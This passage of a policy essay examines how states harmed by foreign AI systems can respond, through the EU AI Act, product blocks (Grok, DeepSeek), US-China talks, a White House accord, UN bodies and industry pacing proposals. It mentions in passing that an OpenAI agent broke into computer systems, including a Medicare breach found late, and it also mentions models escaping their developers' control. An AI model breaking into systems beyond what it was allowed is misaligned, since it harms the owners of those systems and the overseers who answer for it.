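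When someone deliberately misuses an AI model, the developer, the culprit and the victims can all be in different countries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to help attack about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic believed the Chinese government sponsored the hackers, but China denied this. Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts, warned the affected organisations and told the authorities. There is no public record of anyone standing trial.

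A victim's government in a third country would have had no practical power over the hackers and little over Anthropic. It could improve its computer security, which is often the most useful thing a harmed state can do alone. The need for this is growing. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The warnings cover cyber threats of all kinds, so the figures don't show how much AI contributed.

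### What European law can reach

The European Union has more power over foreign AI companies than Australia does because it sets the conditions for selling to about 450 million people. Its AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company or its computers are. Developers based elsewhere must normally appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market.

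The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it false or misleading information. These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how willing the Commission is to use them against the largest American companies.

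Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI and several competitors have signed a code of practice that gives them five days to report a serious cyber security breach once they know their model was involved. European law also covers training to some extent, because a developer must notify the Commission when it knows that a model's training will use more than a certain amount of compute. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to make it safer before selling it anywhere, which protects people in other countries too.

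The Act also covers some AI systems that nobody sells in Europe, if people there use the output. For example, a bank in Paris might pay a firm in Bangalore to rank job applicants using an AI system there. The Act can apply to the firm because the bank uses the ranking in Paris, although the duties for hiring systems don't start until December 2027. Proving a violation would be difficult because a ranked list of applicants looks much the same whether a person or a machine produced it.

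A developer can also avoid the rules by withholding a model from Europe or releasing a weaker version there. Some Europeans will then disguise their location to use the foreign version. If a developer has clearly excluded Europe and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. This keeps the model under the rules, but it may leave a small company responsible for a model it didn't train and can't fully inspect.

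The larger gap is that the Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. It also exempts military and national security uses. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a German health portal, Germany would have relied mainly on its computer crime laws, as Australia did. The Commission would also have little authority over a very powerful model that a developer used only within the company, even if an accident with it could harm Europeans.

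| Harm | Do market-access rules reach it? | What else could the harmed state try? |
|---|---|---|
| A product on sale at home harms its users | Yes | Court cases, blocking the product |
| A foreign firm uses AI to make decisions about people at home | Partly, but violations are hard to detect | Rules for the firm's local customer |
| A developer's test breaks into a computer | Only if the law covers testing and the developer does business there | Criminal law, better security |
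| Foreign hackers misuse a model | Indirectly, if the developer adds safeguards for all its users | Better security, sanctions |
| A developer loses control of a model it never sold | No | An agreement with the source state |

Even where the rules apply, a developer might leave Europe if obeying them meant falling six months behind a rival. The Commission could then do nothing more to slow it down.

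### Blocking an AI product

A state without a market as large as Europe's can still block a product. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines soon after. Within a week X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. British regulators had also opened an investigation, so the blocks may have been only part of the reason. All three countries had restored access by early February.

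The blocks stopped many people in Indonesia from using Grok, but someone in another country could still have used it on a photograph of an Indonesian woman and posted the result. To protect her from that, X needed to change the product everywhere.

Blocking is harder when anyone can copy the model. In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores when the regulator ordered a block. But DeepSeek had published its models for anyone to download, so other companies could offer them from their own servers. That outcome was reasonable for a regulator worried about data going to China, but the block would have been useless if the regulator had been worried about what the model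 could do.

States that restrict American products also risk retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States because of his role in regulating social media. The US government has also criticised Australia's technology rules, according to Cyprus Mail. The European Union, with 27 member countries, can probably withstand such pressure better than Indonesia or Australia can alone. Harmed states could gain some of that strength by adopting identical conditions and agreeing to respond together if the United States punished one of them.

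### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement with the source states could cover the training and testing that market-access rules do not cover. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

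An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain that the attack was an accident before Beijing responded to it as an act of war. A channel doesn't limit what either country builds, though regular talks might lead to limits later.

The dialogue also includes only the United States and China. Like the two polluters in the earlier example, they might agree to avoid catastrophes that threaten both of them but do nothing about fraud, accidents and job losses in other countries. Other countries could still gain a great deal from an agreement they had no part in if it covered catastrophes that threaten everyone.

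### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

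An outside auditor might have found the Medicare breach sooner than OpenAI did, if asked to look. But an auditor works for the company and has no duty to warn a foreign government unless the terms of the audit include one. The accord is a promise to the US president, so Australia can't complain if a company breaks it. The accord gives the American public little more, because Congress didn't vote on it and a later president can ignore it.

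### The United Nations

Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, which created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise evidence without telling governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other body is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society groups. Neither body covers military AI or can make binding rules.

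The panel could still help countries without AI laboratories understand the risks they face, as climate scientists' assessments have done for climate change. Its work will be harder if the leading American companies and their government do not cooperate, because those companies hold much of the evidence.

Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. The Council can bind states, but the United States and China, the two main source states, are permanent members and can each veto any resolution. This is the plainest form of condition 5, because the Assembly, which includes nearly all the harmed states, can't bind those two states, and the Council could bind them only with their consent.

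### Pacing the frontier, and who would decide

Amodei proposed a plan for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. Independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies. The companies would then coordinate how fast they develop new capabilities, and governments would eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

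In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can pace themselves only if they know what their rivals are doing, so the order of the steps makes sense. Evaluators inside each company could provide some of that knowledge. The second step is harder because an agreement among competitors to slow product development could violate competition law, and the public might not be able to tell a safety measure from a cartel. One large company could also spoil the agreement by refusing to join.

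Amodei had earlier favoured narrower cooperation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by restricting rivals' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they supported the coalition's aims. He feared that autocracies would otherwise use powerful AI to entrench themselves and dominate others. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that a race for this lead would have no winner, because nobody yet knew how to control the systems both sides would be building.

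A coalition of democracies would also exclude most of the people whom AI could harm. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates political systems, estimated that 28% of the world's population lived in democracies in 2024. That figure is low partly because V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which doesn't, put the share at about 45%. The all-affected principle would give the excluded majority a claim to a say in the coalition's decisions.

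Supporters of the coalition can reply that including China would give a voice to the Chinese government and not necessarily to its people, and that a few like-minded countries are more likely to reach an agreement than 190 are. Both points are fair, but neither helps people in democracies that the coalition treats as junior partners. A coalition that sets out to beat China also gives China no reason to slow down.

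A coalition could offer people outside it something short of a vote. It could promise to warn any country affected by an AI incident, publish its evaluators' findings, and let the governments of countries without AI companies nominate some of the evaluators. If someone from Australia's AI Safety Institute had been working inside OpenAI in August 2026, and their contract had allowed them to report back, the Australian government might have heard about the Medicare breach about a month earlier.
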